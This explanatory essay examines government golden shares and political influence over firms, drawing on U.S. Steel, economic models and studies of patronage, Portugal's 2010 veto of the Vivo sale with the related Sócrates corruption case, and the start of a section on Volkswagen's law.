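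U.S. Steel and the union then reached a tentative agreement, which WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reported on 19 November. It covers more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites and commits the company to invest $4.5 billion in unionised plants. The union said this gave its members more security than the national security agreement alone. That makes sense, because the commitment is for unionised plants, whereas the golden share does not stop the company from favouring non-union ones. The union had not yet set a date for members to vote. On 23 November, the World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026) was still urging them to reject it.

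WPXI's report does not mention any role for Trump, Lutnick or Kimmitt. That is weak evidence that they stayed out, since a phone call to Burritt might not have become public. The Cleveland-Cliffs deal is more informative, because the union won a large raise and investment promises there even though the president had no such veto over the company. The golden share was therefore not necessary for either. The share may still have helped indirectly. Before the talks ended, some labour experts had expected U.S. Steel's commitments to the government to pressure Cleveland-Cliffs to match them.

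### The case for the share, and its critics

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the share on policy as well as legal grounds. It argues that a traditional security agreement usually sets fixed limits on what a company may do, while a golden share lets the company try to persuade the government that a particular closure or sale would do no harm. The comment also argues that the share makes the company consider the government's interests, much as an agent considers a principal's. It adds that U.S. presidents have long intervened in markets for national security, that such terms require the company's consent, and that many of them appear in earlier agreements.

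Even so, the comment recommends golden shares only for takeovers that pose a moderate danger. A veto over later decisions may not make a very dangerous deal safe, and when the danger is slight, the prospect of government involvement in the company's decisions may drive away a useful investor.

The argument about flexibility is the best of these, since a fixed ban can outlast the need for it. But Trump's personal role does not add flexibility, because the Treasury and Commerce Departments could hold the same conversations with the company, and the charter already gives them the power under every other president. The comment describes the veto as the government's, so its argument does not show why the charter should name Trump.

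The point about consent is weaker. Nippon Steel did agree to the terms, but President Biden had already blocked its purchase and Trump had at first promised to do the same, so the company had to accept the share or risk losing the deal. The precedents are also less reassuring than they sound, because they concern the terms of security agreements, not the share itself. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it is "not normal" for the government to take shares in the companies it reviews.

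Critics have mostly attacked the personal nature of the power. In American Machinist's *Nippon Steel Completes US Steel Takeover*, David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers, called it "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Techdirt compares the arrangement to a kleptocracy, in which rulers use public office to enrich themselves, but nothing in the Granite City episode suggests that Trump or his associates made money. Techdirt argues more convincingly that ordinary national security oversight would go through agencies, whoever was president.

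Scott Lincicome, a trade expert whom Techdirt quotes, rejects the security argument itself because, he says, the U.S. military needs very little domestic steel and buys none of it from U.S. Steel. If he is right, the case for the share rests mainly on jobs and industrial capacity. Those are legitimate aims for an elected government, but a decision about jobs needs much less secrecy than a decision about weapons. The White House could have published its reasons for keeping Granite City open without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

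## Do politicians use control over firms for jobs and patronage?

A single case such as Granite City cannot show whether politicians generally use such powers to win votes. Economists have modelled what a politician gains from a say over a company's workforce. They have also compared thousands of firms and loans, and found that political ties often change who gets jobs and credit around elections. All the evidence below comes from state-owned banks, private banks and companies whose managers know politicians, not from golden shares.

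### Bargaining between a politician and a company

In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) argue that state-owned companies employ too many people, even when everyone in government knows it, because politicians want the surplus jobs. Their examples include overstaffed national airlines and plants of the Italian state steelmaker ILVA that put people on the payroll but never made anything. Workers who would earn less elsewhere, and their unions, have a reason to support whoever protects those jobs.

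In their model, a politician and a manager bargain over how many unneeded workers the company employs. The manager acts for the shareholders. The Treasury may have to pay for the result, but it takes no part in the bargaining. Each side tries to get as much as possible of the following:

- Politician: B(L) − C(T) + b
- Manager: απ + T − wL − b

L is the number of unneeded workers, and w is each one's wage. B(L) is the value of their jobs to the politician, in money terms. T is the net subsidy from the Treasury, and C(T) is the political trouble that the subsidy causes her. C(T) is usually smaller than T because she is spending public money. π is the company's profit before it hires any unneeded workers, and α is the fraction of that profit that belongs to private shareholders. b is a bribe from the manager to the politician, which is negative if she pays him.

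The model separates the power to decide on jobs from the right to the profits, which gives four kinds of company.

| | The Treasury gets most of the profit | Private shareholders get most of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| The politician decides on jobs | State firm | Regulated firm |
| The manager decides on jobs | "Corporatised" firm | Private firm |

If a government holds a golden share over a company's plant closures, the company most resembles the regulated firm, because the shareholders own the profits while a politician has power over some of the jobs.

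In Shleifer and Vishny's model, if bribes are impossible, the politician makes the regulated firm hire until its shareholders have no profit left. Suppose that a company earns £200,000 and each unneeded worker costs £40,000. If private shareholders own all of it, the politician can force it to hire five such workers without spending any public money. If the Treasury owns nine-tenths, it loses £180,000 in profit from the same hiring and will complain. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a regulated private firm may therefore carry more surplus workers than a state-owned one. They also conclude that politicians who control a company would rather have private investors own its profits, because the politicians can then extract more from it.

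Bribes change how many workers a company employs. If a worker costs the company £40,000 and is worth £10,000 to the politician, the manager can pay the politician something in between to let the worker go, and both the manager and the politician gain. If the worker is worth £50,000 to the politician, he stays. When bribes are unrestricted, an unneeded worker keeps his job only if he is worth more to the politician than his wage. Control of the company then affects only who pays whom, not the number of jobs.

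Even a manager who is free to cut jobs may keep them if the Treasury subsidizes them. A politician will agree to the subsidy when she values the jobs more than she minds the political trouble of spending public money. But voters dislike subsidies to rich shareholders, so Shleifer and Vishny expect profitable private companies to shed their surplus workers, while loss-making ones keep theirs and continue to receive subsidies.

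Bribery reduces waste in much of their model, but they do not recommend it. It helps only because a politician imposed the waste. Bribes are also unreliable, because no court will enforce the bargain and the politician can repeat the demand later.

Politicians who compete for votes by promising jobs will want more surplus jobs, while a dictator who feels secure has little use for them and will prefer cash. This suggests that political capture of a veto is a particular danger in democracies with close elections. However, as Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge, their model assumes these motives and does not derive them from how elections work.

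### The price of a veto

Shleifer and Vishny did not model a golden share. The adaptation that follows is not in their paper, and its numbers are invented.

A pure veto is weaker than the control in their model, because Calder's minister cannot make the company hire anyone. Her veto is useful to her only when Calder wants to close Eastmoor. Suppose closing it would save the shareholders £100 million, or five years of losses at £20 million a year, and the minister would give up at most £30 million to keep the jobs.

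If Calder can offer her nothing, she refuses to let the plant close. Her gain is worth £30 million, the shareholders forgo £100 million, and together they are £70 million worse off than if it had closed. If Calder can offer her something, both sides do better with a deal, because she will accept anything worth more than £30 million and the company will pay anything less than £100 million. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, which here gives a price of £65 million.

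| Situation | Eastmoor | Shareholders gain | Minister gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder needs no consent | Closes | £100 million | Nothing |
| Calder needs consent and cannot pay for it | Stays open | Nothing | £30 million |
| Calder needs consent and can pay for it | Closes | £35 million | £65 million |

In the last row, the minister did not use the veto. She consented to the closure Calder wanted, but the veto still cost the shareholders £65 million. A golden share with no refusals in twenty years may therefore have been harmless or very expensive. The veto can also cost shareholders money before anyone asks for consent. If investors see a one-in-four chance that Calder will need to close Eastmoor, they should value the company about £16 million lower because of the veto.

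Instead of paying a bribe, Calder might offer to build a £45 million training centre in another marginal constituency. If the centre is worth £35 million to the minister, she will prefer it to keeping Eastmoor open, and Calder will be £55 million better off. The centre might be useful, and the deal could be legal. It would also look much like an ordinary condition of consent, such as moving the apprentices to another site.

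Where the price falls between 30 and 100 depends on which side can more easily wait. Eastmoor loses about £1.7 million for each month of delay, while the minister loses nothing. The British terms set no deadline, which would help her get a price near the top of the range.

Without a veto, the minister could keep the plant open by paying Calder £100 million of public money. She would do this if she valued the jobs at £30 million and the payment caused her political trouble she valued at £20 million. With the veto, she can keep the jobs without making the payment. The veto moves the cost from taxpayers to shareholders, much as private ownership of the profits does in the original model.

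These sums leave out the losses to the workers and the town. Suppose those came to £120 million in lost wages and falling house prices. Refusing consent would then be right, because the closure would cost more than it saved. Calder and the minister would still agree to close the plant, since the people of Eastmoor are not part of the bargain. A side payment can therefore undo even a justified veto.

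### Election-year jobs in France

The clearest evidence that companies adjust their hiring to help politicians comes from France, where many former officials go on to run large companies. *The Cost of Political Connections* (Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues, 2018) used data on individual plants of publicly traded firms. According to a summary by Schoar (2018), one of the authors, the sample covers 1987 to 2002, and former civil servants made up 11 percent of its chief executives but controlled more than 60 percent of publicly traded assets.

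The authors counted a chief executive as connected if he had once been a close adviser to a minister. They compared connected and unconnected firms in election years and other years, and in cities with close and one-sided elections. In election years, connected firms added jobs faster, opened more plants and closed fewer. The differences were largest in cities with close elections, and they remained after the authors allowed for a firm's size and whether the state had once owned it.

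The executives also did favours for mayors of the other party, and mayors with more political influence received more of them. Ideology is therefore an unlikely explanation, because executives who wanted their own side to win would have helped the other party's mayors much less.

The companies seem to have gained nothing in return. *The Cost of Political Connections* found no evidence that they received larger local subsidies or tax breaks. The Review of Finance's summary of the paper puts connected firms' return on assets 1 to 2 percent lower than that of unconnected firms. Profitability also fell after a connected chief executive took over. Schoar and her colleagues suspect that these executives used company money to improve their own standing among the political elite.

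That differs from Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which the manager acts for the shareholders and wants something in exchange for surplus jobs. The French executives appear to have provided the jobs without asking for anything in return. If Calder's chief executive hoped to become a minister, he might never ask to close Eastmoor before an election, so a golden share would make no difference.

A newer German study, *Do Politicians Affect Firm Outcomes?* (Diegmann, Pohlan and Weber, 2025), found that connections do benefit companies. It linked members of the federal parliament and election candidates to all German firms. It examined what happened after new appointments to a company's leadership, and compared candidates just above and just below the cutoff for a seat on their party's list. These candidates are likely to be similar apart from whether they entered parliament, so a difference between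 their companies probably comes from the seat.

In Germany, connected firms were less likely to go out of business, and their workforces gradually grew, but they did not become more productive. The 2024 version of *Do Politicians Affect Firm Outcomes?* attributes the effect more to better credit ratings than to subsidies or public contracts. Lenders may have expected the government to help a connected firm in trouble, or had better information about it. The German pattern is closer to private capture than the French one because the company benefits, but in both countries connected firms employed more people without becoming more efficient.

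### Cheap credit in return for jobs

Brazilian politicians could offer companies loans from the national development bank, BNDES, in return for jobs. The president appoints and can dismiss the bank's chief executive and board. Between 1995 and 2006, BNDES loans helped finance projects that made up about 30 percent of the country's manufacturing investment.

In *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, Carvalho examined whether firms eligible for loans from a government-owned bank hired more in states where a governor allied with the president was up for re-election. His data covered more than 13,000 manufacturing firms, and his main sample was about 1,500 firms with more than 500 workers on average. He compared states with allied governors to other states as the governors came up for re-election. He also compared industries that the government had listed as priorities for the bank to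 others.

Large firms in the priority industries increased employment in the allied states by 6.6 to 10 percent, mostly one to two years before the governor's re-election race. That is about 133,000 to 201,000 jobs, or 18 to 36 percent of all the jobs these firms created over the period, depending on the method. The bank's lending in those states rose by 27 percent over four years. Carvalho found no such growth among firms outside the priority industries, or among smaller firms, which relied less on the bank. The effect was also weak where the governor had won the previous election easily.

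This is close to the exchange in Shleifer and Vishny's model, with a cheap loan as the subsidy. A loan has an advantage over a promise of future tax breaks because the company gets the money at once and doesn't have to trust the politician. The bank's large loans also specified where the company would invest, so officials could check that it had kept its side of the bargain.

Most of the jobs were not new to Brazil. Companies with plants in several states grew faster in the allied states and then more slowly elsewhere, while their total employment rose only temporarily. A politician who counts the jobs saved at one plant, such as Granite City, should therefore subtract any lost at others.

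Carvalho inferred the exchange from the timing, the places and the kinds of firms involved, because he could not observe politicians asking for jobs. He tested whether export support, local tax breaks and government contracts could explain the results instead, and found that they could not, though he accepts that some unrecorded policy might. He did not estimate how much the shift in jobs cost the economy.

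Other countries show similar election cycles in lending. The economist Serdar Dinç found in 2005 that government-owned banks in emerging markets increase their lending in election years relative to private banks. That alone is weak evidence about jobs, since a bank can lend more without any borrower hiring anyone, so Carvalho's data on individual plants are valuable.

Politicians can influence banks without owning them. Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati, in *Private Credit under Political Influence*, studied French credit records from 2007 to 2017. They found that private banks lent 9 to 14 percent more to companies in a powerful incumbent's constituency in a year when the incumbent faced a contested election. Banks that did more of this lending then won a larger share of the market for loans to local public bodies. The politicians' influence came from their control over those bodies' borrowing.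 Of these studies, this one is probably the closest to a golden share, because the politician has power over something the company needs, and the company can respond to that power without receiving an order.

### Party appointments at Italian banks

Patronage was unusually visible in Italy's state-owned banks. Until 1993, a committee appointed the banks' leaders, and parties held seats on it in proportion to their strength in Parliament. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, reports that in 1992 the committee met three times and filled 131 posts, 72 of them in a single day. Newspapers reported the party loyalties of many chairmen, so she could test whether these loyalties affected the banks' loans.

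She compared the interest rates that 85 banks charged between 1991 and 1995. In her sample of 6,968 companies, she matched each borrower from a state-owned bank with a private bank's borrower of similar size and identical credit risk, in the same industry and part of the country. In most cases the two borrowers were the same company, borrowing from both kinds of bank in the same year. After she allowed for differences between the banks, the state-owned ones charged 0.44 percentage points less. On a loan of €1 million, that would save the borrower €4,400 a year.

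This discount could have causes other than political favouritism. A government might want cheap credit for companies that private banks neglect, or the managers of state-owned banks might set prices badly. So Sapienza looked at 36 state-owned banks whose chairmen had a known party, and found that they charged less in provinces where that party was stronger. The effect was small. The largest party won 7 percent of the vote in Bolzano and 52 percent in Avellino, and the same borrower would pay 0.09 percentage points less in Avellino, or €900 a year on €1 million.

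Sapienza thinks she may have underestimated the effect, partly because the old parties collapsed in scandals after 1993, which made their chairmen's loyalties harder to identify. But the party effect is only a fifth of the general discount, so most of the discount could have other causes. The appointments are better evidence of patronage than the interest rates, because parties openly shared out the top jobs, regardless of how the chairmen then used them.

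Golden shares offer much less of this kind of patronage, since the one in U.S. Steel comes with only one board seat. But a veto can create other opportunities for patronage. A minister with no right to appoint anyone at Calder could let the board know that hiring a party colleague as an adviser would help its request to close Eastmoor.

### How far the evidence applies to a veto

Ownership, credit and personal connections let a politician encourage a company to do something new. In Brazil, companies expanded because they got cheap loans to do so. A veto can only block a company's decisions, so it should be better at keeping old plants open than at getting new ones built. For golden shares, the French finding that connected firms closed fewer plants in election years is therefore more relevant than the finding that they opened more.

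These percentages also aren't estimates of how many jobs a golden share preserves. The 6.6 to 10 percent in Brazil reflects how much large manufacturers there depended on one bank, and how valuable its loans were. A veto might have a stronger effect on a plant it covers by name and none on the rest of the company.

Politicians may also risk less with a golden share than with a state-owned bank. A bank that makes bad loans for political reasons eventually needs public money, and voters may notice. In 1995, bad loans at Italy's state-owned banks came to 57 percent of their capital, almost double the figure for private banks. A refusal under a golden share doesn't show up in the public accounts this way unless the government also owns many ordinary shares, as Lower Saxony does at Volkswagen.

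The motive does carry over. In France and Brazil, the extra jobs appeared where and when they were most useful to politicians. Politicians will presumably value jobs just as much when their influence comes from a veto rather than from a bank or a friendly executive.

Researchers could also use this method to study golden shares, but they would have few cases. Carvalho had data on thousands of firms and several elections, whereas the U.S. president has had one golden share in a steelmaker for less than two years. Researchers would need the date of every request for consent, the answer, any conditions, and the election results in the places affected. They would need approvals as well as refusals, because consent given in return for a political favor looks like any other approval.

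### When keeping the jobs is good policy

Some economists take a more favourable view of government control, which Sapienza calls the social view. They argue that governments own banks and companies to correct market failures. A private bank will refuse an unprofitable loan even if the borrower's project would benefit a whole region. Similarly, Calder's shareholders save £20 million a year by closing Eastmoor but do not pay for the town's unemployment. Economists who hold a third view, the agency view, accept that the government means well but expect poorly motivated managers to waste the money.

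In a footnote, Shleifer and Vishny allow that the politician in their model might want something socially useful from the company, such as less pollution, instead of surplus jobs. The bargaining works the same way, but the result is good for the public.

Some recent evidence supports the social view. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied a large, unexpected expansion of lending by Brazil's government-owned commercial banks that was meant to increase competition in a concentrated market. Private banks cut their interest rates, especially for smaller firms, and employment grew at a lower cost per job than under comparable policies. But companies that relied on the government banks took on much more debt, and more of them defaulted. In an earlier draft, Joaquim and colleagues called the job gains at individual firms small and suggested the direct benefits were limited.

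Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?*, reviewed 70 papers on the bank that Carvalho studied. They concluded that its loans generally raise investment, employment and exports, particularly when borrowers are small or medium-sized. Two of the four authors work for the bank, so they had some interest in reaching this conclusion. It is still compatible with Carvalho's, because a bank can help small firms while politicians steer its large loans towards their allies.

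Comparisons between countries are also more favorable to state ownership than studies of individual loans. Panizza, in *State-Owned Commercial Banks*, found no reliable connection between state ownership of banks and the size of a country's financial system, and no sign that state ownership slows economic growth. The harm from political lending may be too small to show in national figures, or benefits elsewhere may offset it.

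Sapienza and Carvalho both tested the social view directly and found evidence against it. Italy's state-owned banks gave the largest discounts to large firms, not to the small firms they should have favored if they had wanted to help companies that private banks neglected. The companies in Sapienza's sample also used less than 14 percent of their private credit lines on average, so they could have borrowed more from private banks. In Brazil, the extra jobs did not go mainly to states with slow growth, and the smaller firms that most needed credit did not expand.

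In a simple comparison, the interest-rate discount at Italy's state-owned banks was 0.45 percentage points in the south and 0.18 in the north. The larger discount in the south could reflect an effort to reduce poverty, since the south was much poorer and had about four times the unemployment rate. But it could also reflect political patronage, which was more common there.

Whether a refusal helps the public depends largely on what the workers would do otherwise. In Shleifer and Vishny's account, society loses what an unneeded worker could have produced elsewhere, not his wage. If Eastmoor's workers could soon find similar jobs in the next town, keeping the plant open wastes most of what the company pays them. If they have no other work within reach, the waste is much smaller, and the refusal may be sensible even when the minister's only motive is to win the seat.

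## Why did Portugal block the sale of Vivo in 2010?

On 30 June 2010 the Portuguese government used its golden share in Portugal Telecom (PT), the former state telephone company, to block the sale of PT's stake in Vivo, Brazil's leading mobile operator. Four weeks later, PT sold the same stake to the same buyer for €350 million more, and the government did not object. No Portuguese factory was at risk, so the wish to save jobs before an election explains little. The government said it was acting in the national interest, but it may instead have been bargaining. Prosecutors allege corruption, accusing José Sócrates, the prime minister at the time, of taking money to favour the group of a banker with interests in PT.

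### The bids and the veto

PT and the Spanish company Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, a Dutch holding company that owned about 60 percent of Vivo. On 6 May, Telefónica offered €5.7 billion in cash for PT's half, according to its stock exchange filing *Significant Event* (2010). PT refused. Brazil was its only significant foreign market, and it had described leaving as "amputating" its future, according to CIOL's *Portugal blocks Vivo sale, court battle looms*.

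Telefónica raised its offer to €6.5 billion on 1 June, and PT called a shareholders' meeting for the end of the month. Telefónica used its stake of about 8.5 percent in PT to propose an extra dividend of at least €1 a share if the sale went through, as Telecompaper's *Telefonica proposes extra dividend if PT holders OK Vivo bid* reported. The dividend would have paid PT's shareholders about €900 million.

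The government first tried to stop the sale without a veto. Sócrates said publicly that the state was prepared to use its golden share, Connectivity Business News reported. Three days before the meeting, the government told one of PT's shareholders to vote against the offer, according to the same publication's *PT shareholder told to vote against Vivo bid* (2010). Telefónica raised its bid again on 29 June, to €7.15 billion. *An Iberian falling out*, a journal account of the dispute, says that within hours the government asked state-owned bank shareholders to vote no, but feared their votes would not be enough.

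Telefónica reported that Portugal Telecom (PT) shareholders backed the sale, with 73.9 percent of the votes cast in favour and 26.1 percent against. Holders of 68.7 percent of PT's capital were present, so the votes in favour represented roughly half of all PT's shares. Telefónica was itself a PT shareholder and, as the bidder, had an interest in approving the sale. But even if it voted all its shares in favour, about 70 percent of the remaining votes also supported the sale.

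The state then voted against the offer with its 500 class A shares, out of almost 897 million shares in the company. The chairman of the meeting interpreted this as a rejection, according to Connectivity Business News. Telefónica called the veto illegal and said PT's board had told the meeting the same. Publicly, PT said only that some legal matters needed clarification and that the board would get legal opinions, as City AM's *Portugal vetoes PT Vivo sale* reported.

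### How the sale went through

On 8 July the European Court of Justice ruled that Portugal's special rights in PT broke European Union law. A source close to the deal told Thorley (2010) that the ruling would put pressure on the government to reconsider, and that a negotiated solution could give it an "honourable exit".

PT asked Telefónica for more time. Telefónica refused and let its offer expire, as The Financial Express' *Telefonica gives up on PT's Vivo stake* reported. Telefónica could then ask arbitrators to dissolve Brasilcel, the company through which it and PT controlled Vivo. But on 28 July the two companies signed an agreement at €7.5 billion.

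| Date in 2010 | Price for PT's half of Brasilcel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | €5.7 billion | PT refused |
| 1 June | €6.5 billion | PT called a shareholders' meeting |
| 29 June | €7.15 billion | Shareholders accepted the next day, but the government vetoed the sale |
| 28 July | €7.5 billion | PT and Telefónica signed, and the government dropped its veto |

PT immediately announced that it would spend half the money on a 22 percent stake in Oi, another Brazilian operator, according to Capacity Media's *Telefonica wins control of Brazil's Vivo*. The Vivo sale closed on 27 September. Telecompaper's *Portugal Telecom eliminates golden shares* reports that PT's shareholders abolished the state's special rights in 2011.

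### Was Vivo a strategic interest?

On the day of the veto, Sócrates said only that the government was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*). He explained the decision more fully in court fifteen years later (Observador's live coverage, *Operação Marquês. "Caro amigo" Salgado?*). He said he had opposed PT's departure from Brazil because he did not want PT to become a tiny company, and that he had met with his ministers and they had decided to use the golden share. He said they lifted the veto after PT's chairman, Henrique Granadeiro, proposed selling Vivo and buying into Oi instead.

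PT had a business reason to stay in Brazil. Its revenue from everything except Vivo was about €3.7 billion in 2007 and had not grown by 2010. PT also had good reason to sell, since Vivo had brought in only about a tenth of PT's net profit in 2009 and Telefónica was offering more than €7 billion for it.

The Oi purchase fits Sócrates's explanation if he wanted PT to have some business in Brazil. But PT exchanged equal control, with Telefónica, of Vivo, Brazil's leading mobile company, for a minority stake in an operator that was fourth in mobile, though dominant in fixed lines. If the national interest lay in Vivo itself, the government gave up that interest within a month.

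It is also unclear why this was Portugal's interest and not just PT's. Vivo's network served customers in Brazil, unlike Calder's armour plate, which matters to the army of the country that holds the veto. A bigger PT might have employed more engineers in Lisbon, or been harder for a foreign company to buy. A government can reasonably want those things, but Portugal's would have had to explain why they outweighed the wishes of the shareholders who owned the business. The phrase "the national interest" could refer to any of these reasons, so the government could use it without committing to one.

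The European ruling makes the government's motive harder to determine. By mid-July the government had lost in court and needed a way to back down. The Oi deal may have satisfied the government's concern about Brazil or simply given it an excuse to retreat.

### Did the veto raise the price?

The final price was €1.8 billion above Telefónica's first offer, as Light Reading (2010) noted. Telefónica had offered €1.45 billion of that increase before the veto. It added only €350 million afterwards, or 4.9 percent, which is about 39 cents per PT share.

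Even this overstates the gain if Telefónica would have paid its June price in full when the sale closed. Under the July agreement, PT received €4.5 billion at closing, €1 billion in December 2010 and €2 billion in October 2011. PT could take the last payment three months early for about €25 million less, which implies an interest rate of around 5 percent a year. At that rate, the delay cost PT about €115 million, so the July price was worth about €235 million more than the June one.

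The prospect of a veto may have pushed up the earlier bids too, since a generous offer is harder to block. But Telefónica also had to persuade PT's shareholders, and PT had refused its first bid before the threat became public. The bids alone do not show how much each reason mattered.

If the government was using the veto to get a better price, it took a large risk. Telefónica withdrew its offer in July, and PT could have spent months in arbitration without a buyer. Sócrates testified that PT got the veto lifted by showing that it had an alternative in Brazil, which suggests that he was bargaining over something other than price. PT won consent with an investment the government liked, much as Calder might have offered a training centre. Telefónica may have added the last €350 million to avoid a long legal fight.

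### Who gained from it?

The higher price benefited Portugal Telecom's shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The company told them that the sale would allow a special dividend of €1.65 a share, or about €1.5 billion in total. It also planned to reduce its debt, pay its employees a bonus, and fund pension liabilities that it was transferring to the state. If it had paid out all of the extra €350 million, a shareholder with 8 percent of the company would have received about €28 million.

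The gains from the Oi deal were shared more selectively. Latin Finance (2010) quoted an analyst who estimated that two of Oi's main shareholders, Andrade Gutierrez and La Fonte, were getting 24 times the value of their shares. He thought the deal would have looked like much better value if the money had gone to all of Oi's shareholders. Those two companies may have gained more from PT's wish to stay in Brazil than PT's own investors did, but this doesn't show that the Portuguese government meant to help them.

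For PT's investors, the result depended mostly on the stake in Oi. PT spent €3.75 billion on it, half the €7.5 billion sale price and nearly eleven times the increase in price after the veto. If the stake turned out to be worth a tenth less than PT paid, the loss would cancel that increase.

### From Oi to the collapse of Portugal Telecom

PT completed its purchase in March 2011 and ended up with about a quarter of Oi. The two companies later agreed to merge, with PT putting its Portuguese business into Oi in return for shares. Oi's *Form 6-K* (2014), filed in connection with an offer of its shares, described that business for investors.

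The merger went badly almost at once. PT had lent almost €900 million to Rioforte, a company in the Espírito Santo family's business group. Rioforte failed to repay it in July 2014, so PT had to accept a smaller share of the merged company. Oi sold the Portuguese business to the telecoms group Altice in 2015 and sought protection from its creditors in 2016, leaving PT's old shareholders with a minority stake in a failing Brazilian company.

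The veto probably contributed to PT's purchase of a stake in Oi. According to Sócrates, the government would not let PT sell Vivo until it had an alternative in Brazil. But PT's managers had also resisted leaving Brazil, so they might have bought into Oi without government pressure. The merger with Oi was a separate decision, made after Sócrates had left office and the state had lost its golden share. It would have been much less likely if PT had not already owned a quarter of Oi, so the veto may be an indirect cause of the merger.

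The Rioforte loan was unrelated to the veto. PT could have lent the same money if it had kept Vivo, or if it had sold Vivo in June and never invested in Oi. The loan raises a question about private influence over PT, because the Espírito Santo family's bank was one of PT's large shareholders. Such influence would have worked through PT's managers and would not have required a golden share.

Sócrates blames his successor, Pedro Passos Coelho, whose government he accused in court of actively helping to ruin PT. Sócrates left office in 2011 and has an obvious reason to look for later causes, but the decisions that did the most visible damage were made after he left.

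### The case against Sócrates

Ricardo Salgado ran Banco Espírito Santo, his family's bank. In Operação Marquês, a corruption case that led to Sócrates's arrest in 2014, prosecutors allege that Sócrates took money to benefit the construction company Lena, the Algarve resort Vale do Lobo and the bank's parent group. The case also covers PT's business in Brazil. If the prosecutors are right about Vivo, the veto was an example of private capture.

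RTP's *Operação Marquês. Julgamento retoma na terça-feira após interrupção de três semanas* lists 22 charges against him:

- three of passive corruption (taking bribes) as a holder of political office
- 13 of money laundering
- six of aggravated tax fraud

The 21 defendants face a total of 117 charges and deny any wrongdoing. Prosecutors say Sócrates was the true beneficiary of about €34 million in transfers, and allege that he received money through foreign accounts and front men such as his friend, the businessman Carlos Santos Silva. They also allege that Salgado bribed PT's managers, including Granadeiro and the former chief executive Zeinal Bava, according to CNN Portugal's *Sócrates começou finalmente a ser julgado e a polémica estalou* (2025).

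The prosecution claims that the government only pretended to reject the sale of Vivo, and that Sócrates and Salgado had an understanding about it. Sócrates called this accusation crazy, and told the court that Salgado had asked him not to use the golden share and that the two were not friends. As he left the building, he told reporters that the money in the case belongs to someone else. Lawyers for the PT managers also rejected the charges in their opening statements, which Observador's *Operação Marquês. Objetivo do julgamento "é a humilhação", segundo José Sócrates* summarised. Granadeiro's lawyer said his decisions had always served PT, and Bava's said he had returned all the money he received from the Espírito Santo group.

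The public sequence of bids and announcements fits two explanations. The veto may have been a pretence that gave PT a few weeks to get a higher price and arrange the Oi deal. Or the government may have sincerely opposed the sale, then accepted a compromise after losing in the European court.

Knowing when the government learned of the Oi plan would help to decide between them. If Sócrates or Salgado had been preparing it before 30 June, the veto would look much more staged. Sócrates testified that the government did not know of Oi as an alternative until PT presented its proposal to the public works ministry. He also said he had talked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, about creating a large Portuguese-Brazilian operator, which both thought would be difficult. Yet in the same session he said he had never discussed telecommunications with Lula. Those two statements are hard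 to reconcile, though a general conversation about a joint operator would not show that he knew about the Oi deal.

His claim that Salgado opposed the veto would seriously weaken the prosecution's account if true. He says recorded telephone calls between them confirm they disagreed over Vivo. But he also says Salgado was already facing criminal proceedings when they spoke, so the calls came well after the veto and both men had reason to be careful. Salgado now has Alzheimer's disease, and his lawyer said when the trial opened that he did not know it was starting.

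Sócrates also argues that the trial is invalid. Observador's *Sócrates acusa Costa de covardia por silêncio em relação a Manuel Pinho* (2025) reports his claim that the Lisbon appeal court, whose ruling sent him to trial, had no power to indict him. Diário de Notícias' *Um ano depois e sem advogado, Sócrates regressa a tribunal* reports that he complained to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2026 that Portugal had violated his rights, and that the government denies violating them.

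The main trial began on 3 July 2025 and has moved slowly. After a year, the judges had sat for 85 days and heard 91 witnesses, while the prosecution alone had listed about 225, according to Observador's *Um ano de julgamento da Operação Marquês*. The article estimated that the trial would last another one or two years. In that first year, Sócrates spoke at length about PT but said little about the money, which is widely seen as the strongest part of the prosecution's case. He resumed his testimony in September 2026.

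The claim that Sócrates sold the Vivo veto remains an allegation. ABC Color's *El ex primer ministro portugués Sócrates afronta un nuevo juicio por blanqueo* (2026) reports that he still had no final judgment against him in the main case in October 2026. A separate trial of Sócrates and Santos Silva, on charges of laundering money between 2011 and 2014, was due to begin on 30 October 2026. Diário de Notícias' *Operação Marquês. Juiz recusa iniciar julgamento do processo mais pequeno* reports that the presiding judge refused to open it and sent the case to the main trial because the facts overlap. Rosa and Godinho (2026), in *Sócrates. Julgamento do processo principal da Operação Marquês arrisca-se a ser suspenso?*, then asked whether this could also interrupt the main trial.

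## Whose interests has Lower Saxony's veto at Volkswagen served?

Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, owns 20 percent of the carmaker's voting shares, and a federal statute known as the Volkswagen Law makes that stake a blocking minority. The state therefore has a veto without a golden share, unlike Portugal's government, which used 500 special shares to block the Vivo sale. Lower Saxony also has two seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees Volkswagen's managers, and can join the employees' representatives there to outvote the other owners. Supporters say this protects a region that depends on one company, while critics say it keeps open plants that Volkswagen no longer needs.

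### The bargain behind the law

The Nazi regime founded Volkswagen shortly before the Second World War, partly with the assets of the trade unions it had crushed. British administrators later handed the company to Lower Saxony, as Reuters' *VW-Chef Blume plant umfassenden Konzernumbau* (2026) recounts. In the 1950s the unions, the workers, the federal government and the state all claimed it. *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2007), a judgment by the European Court of Justice (EuGH), records Germany's account that the workers and unions gave up their claims in 1959 in return for protection from a single dominant shareholder.

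The two governments signed a treaty that November. Under *§ 5 VwGmbHVtr*, as reproduced on gesetze.legal, Volkswagen's articles had to give each government two board seats and require a majority of more than 80 percent for the most important shareholder votes. The Volkswagen Law of 1960 then turned the company into a stock corporation and put these terms into statute. Each government kept 20 percent of the shares, and the federal government later sold its stake. The table compares the law's special rules, most of which Schmid and Buhr reprint, with the position today.

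| Subject | Rule before the 2007 judgment | Rule now |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per shareholder | No more than 20 percent, however many shares it owned | No cap |
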